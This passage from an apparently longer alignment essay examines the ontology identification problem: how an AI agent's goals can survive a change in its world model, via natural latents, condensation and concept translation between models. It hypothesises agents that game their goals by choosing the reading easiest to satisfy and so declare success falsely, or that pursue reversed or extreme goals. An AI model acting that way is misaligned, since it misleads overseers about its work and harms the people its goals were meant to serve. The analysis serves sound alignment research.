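This is correct about such agents, but it doesn't guarantee that the utility function still refers to what its programmers meant. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers may not know what the universe is made of at the most basic level, even if their definition seems precise. Suppose every hypothesis available to the agent is about classical atoms. If the agent's language is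 rich enough, it can still predict quantum experiments, for instance by supposing that an enormous classical machine calculates the results. The agent would then look for carbon atoms among the machine's parts.

This could make the agent behave strangely. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in such a machine, and that nothing it does can change the amount of carbon there. If the machine exists, all the agent's options are equally good. The agent's choices therefore depend only on the 0.1 per cent chance that the machine does not exist, and it acts as if it were certain of that.

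Keeping a single language therefore leaves the programmers to make sure in advance that the utility function gives sensible values under hypotheses they may not have thought of. De Blanc suggests a similar approach, in which the programmers specify a family of models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on.

### Variables that a rival model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist, whatever the new model turns out to be. They consider latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and suppose that the old and new models give them exactly the same probabilities. A latent variable Λ may meet two conditions:

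- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. Everything that the two parts have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough by itself to determine Λ.

A variable that meets both is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the old model's Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable M in the new model that satisfies mediation. In the exact case, the argument is short:

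1. By redundancy, there are functions f and g such that Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Since the models agree about X₁ and X₂, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are equal according to the new model too.
2. Fix the value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f(X₁) gives no information about g(X₂).
3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are equal, so each gives complete information about the other.
4. Both can be true only if f(X₁) has just one possible value once M is fixed. So M determines Λ.

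They also prove the converse, that a variable satisfying mediation has this guarantee only if it also satisfies redundancy. The new model might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Λ has to be a function of whatever latent variable the new model uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone.

The theorem allows for errors in the two conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two answers usually match, but they often differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

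Temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large portion is enough to estimate the temperature very accurately. Once the temperature is known, knowing the detailed motions in one portion is almost no help in predicting those in a distant one. A cubic millimetre of helium at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, enough to estimate the temperature to about 5 parts in a billion.

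This partly solves the problem of de Blanc's quantum agent. If the agent's new model explains how the parts of a gas are related, the model contains something that determines the old temperature, whether or not it includes atoms. But the theorem doesn't determine which temperature scale to use. Any reversible relabelling is equally good, so Thomson's scales of 1848 and 1854 count as the same latent variable. The choice of scale wouldn't affect an agent that had to keep a room at 20 degrees, but it could change the decisions of an agent that had to maximise the average temperature of several rooms.

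### What a scientific revolution breaks

Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive in future theories. How far this works depends on which of the theorem's assumptions still hold when one theory replaces another.

*Agreement on predictions* is the most obvious problem, since scientists usually replace a theory because it made a wrong prediction. In the corridor, the old model predicts that the agent will reach the right end in three moves, and the new one predicts four. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem only to parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, but successive theories seldom agree exactly even there. For example, Galileo's law and Newton's differ slightly for a stone dropped from any height. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for this kind of disagreement.

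A lack of *shared observations* is less often a problem. Lavoisier and Priestley, for example, could agree about weights and volumes. An agent that gets new sensors along with its new model may have no such shared observations. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's inputs and actions stay the same.

The theorem's *mediation* condition can fail in the new theory. John Bell proved in 1964 that, unless one measurement influences the other, no variable fixed at the source of certain pairs of quantum particles can explain the correlations between measurements on them for every choice of what to measure. A physicist who accepts quantum mechanics therefore can't always explain what two distant parts of the world have in common in the way the condition requires.

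*Redundancy* fails for many old concepts. In the ring, no observation reveals which room the robot is in, so the theorem gives no guarantee about room A. "Rich in phlogiston" comes much closer to satisfying redundancy, because chemists could recognise such a metal either by heating it in air or by putting it into acid. Having more than one such test is close to the condition under which Schurz proved that an old expression has a counterpart and that all its counterparts agree within the domain.

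Like Schurz's theorem, this one does not show that an old word and its counterpart have the same referent.

Some researchers hope for much more than the theorem provides, namely that any sufficiently capable intelligence will discover the same natural divisions in the world. An AI's concepts would then largely mirror those of human science, and it would be much easier to give it the goals we intend. *An ontology of representations* disputes the family of hypotheses behind this hope, and the gas example also suggests caution. Ten helium atoms fix the temperature only to within about 26 per cent, so temperature is a natural latent for someone who looks at large portions of gas but not for someone who looks at a few atoms at a time.

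### Economical models instead of economical mappings

A related theory by Sam Eisenstat uses economy differently. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep information in notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The best system is the one in which clerks fetch the least text, whatever combination of questions a visitor asks.

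*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so anyone who asks for the first two has to read 4 bits. But those two words together contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic is stored once, in its own notebook, the number of bits read for any combination of questions exactly equals the information in the answer.

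Eisenstat proved that two systems that both come close to the minimum must contain approximately corresponding concepts. This is a reason to expect economy to preserve concepts when the old and new models are both economical ways of answering the same questions. The result depends on the economy of the models, not of the mapping between them, so it doesn't guarantee that a short rule connecting two badly organised models will preserve concepts.

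The correspondence may not be one-to-one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects to be able to match concepts individually if they bear on sufficiently different things. Otherwise, he can conclude only that each concept in one model is determined by a small group of concepts in the other. A preference about one old concept would then become a preference about some combination of new ones.

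The theory is at an early stage. Demski notes that the minimum cannot always be reached, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models and got mostly sensible results, but did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts. *Condensation and relevance* also explains that the two agents must already agree on something, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

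### Translating between present AI systems

Researchers already translate between the internal concepts of different AI systems. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) describes a way to map one language model's internal features into a reference space whose dimensions have human-readable labels, so researchers don't have to label each new model's features from scratch. One version simplifies the mapping by allowing only rotations and reflections. If both spaces have 1,000 dimensions, this restriction cuts the number of freely adjustable values from a million to about half a million.

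A translation can be consistent and still reverse the meaning. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with concepts labelled in Latin and in English. Translating *unum* as "one" and *nulla* as "zero" gives consistent results, yet the concept labelled *unum* matches "zero". An agent whose goal was translated this way would pursue the opposite of what its programmers wanted. Training a probe, a simple program that detects a concept from a model's internal activity, makes it possible to correct the labels. As in the ring, samples provide the evidence needed to choose between translations that are equally consistent.

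People who evaluate an AI's behaviour may also misunderstand it, so it can be unclear what their ratings refer to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a translation from the features of a highly capable model to those of a human evaluator. The translation has to produce what the evaluator believed, so if she missed something in a video, the translation should leave it out. Like Grandy's principle of humanity, this helps explain her rating, but an agent would still have to work out what she would have wanted if she had seen everything.

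*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) deals with goals more directly. The agent's description of its surroundings changes at every step, but its goals stay fixed. The agent is not allowed to remove a goal it has achieved or add one it has worked out for itself. If a goal is generic, such as "a mug", the agent ties it to the first suitable object it observes, without copying features that are irrelevant to the task. This amounts to naming by sample, and it has the qua problem, since the agent must already know which features of the mug are relevant.

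*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that explores unfamiliar games, writes a program that models each one, and revises the program when it turns out to contain the wrong kinds of object. The agent then infers what the goal might be within the revised model instead of translating an earlier goal. This makes sense for a game, whose goal the agent can discover by playing. It would not work for a preference that exists only because programmers had it, unless the agent could get more evidence from them.

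### What the word picked out and what people wanted

All these methods try to keep track of a concept. But even if an agent knows exactly what a word referred to, it may not know what the person who used it wanted. Suppose a wealthy buyer in Beijing in 1700 could have told an artificial agent to buy jade. The agent later learns that there are two minerals, and that craftsmen have started carving the second. What it should buy depends on why the buyer wanted jade:

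| The buyer wanted | Fine jadeite | Dull, cracked nephrite | Convincing green glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mineral | no | yes | no |
| the look | yes | no | yes |
| a part in the tradition of jade carving | yes, once carvers adopted it | no | no |

If LaPorte is right about the history, "jade" in 1700 referred to nephrite. An agent that preserved that referent would serve a mineral collector well, but it might buy cracked nephrite for someone who cared about the look. Fine jadeite would suit that buyer better, even if the word "jade" had never applied to it.

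Before jadeite arrived, the best pieces satisfied all three descriptions, so the buyer might not know which one he wanted, and the agent couldn't tell from his earlier purchases. The agent could show him a piece of jadeite to find out, but he might still have to make up his mind.

Mathematicians have a comparable problem. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that one can translate the statements two mathematical communities accept without translating their examples, provisional commitments or ways of investigating. So we can know what a community believes without knowing what it is trying to find out.

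### What carries over from the history of science

Gaps between candidates matter here too, so an agent told to collect gold would be fairly safe under any change of physics. The history also shows that success in a limited range teaches us little, which is a much bigger problem for an agent than for a historian. Chemists and physicists mostly used their words for things they came across. An agent that maximises a utility function looks for the states with the highest values, and these may well be states that nobody had considered when the words seemed clear.

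For example, suppose programmers who think in Newtonian terms tell an agent to maximise the number of years people spend happy, and the agent then learns about relativity. For every life the programmers had heard of, counting years by Earth's clocks gives virtually the same total as counting them by the person's own clock. But someone who travels at 60 per cent of the speed of light and is happy for 80 years by her own clock is happy for 100 years by clocks on Earth. The agent therefore has a reason to send happy people into space at enormous speed if it counts years by Earth's clocks, but not if it counts them by each person's own clock.

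Field's rule for "mass" suggests a cautious policy of acting only on preferences that hold under every candidate translation. The agent would then still try to make people on Earth happier but would have no reason to launch them. The policy is less useful in the ring, where no room is better than another under all four mappings, so the robot would have no reason to move.

Charity towards past speakers does not carry over well to an AI's preferences. Historians do little harm when they choose the reading that makes an old theory mostly true, but an agent that chose the reading under which its goals were easiest to satisfy could declare success without doing anything useful. De Blanc's method avoids this particular danger because it chooses φ without using the utility function. Views on which later usage settles what earlier speakers meant carry a similar risk, because an agent whose own later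 usage counted could hardly ever be wrong about its instructions.

Stahl left books and experiments from which we can work out what he wanted "phlogiston" to explain, but a utility function written as a formula contains no record of its purpose. An agent would have to look for that purpose in what its programmers wrote, accepted and rejected. Unlike Stahl, though, the programmers may still be alive when the model changes. Before acting, the agent could show them cases where the candidate translations give different results, such as the traveller's 80 years, and ask which they prefer.
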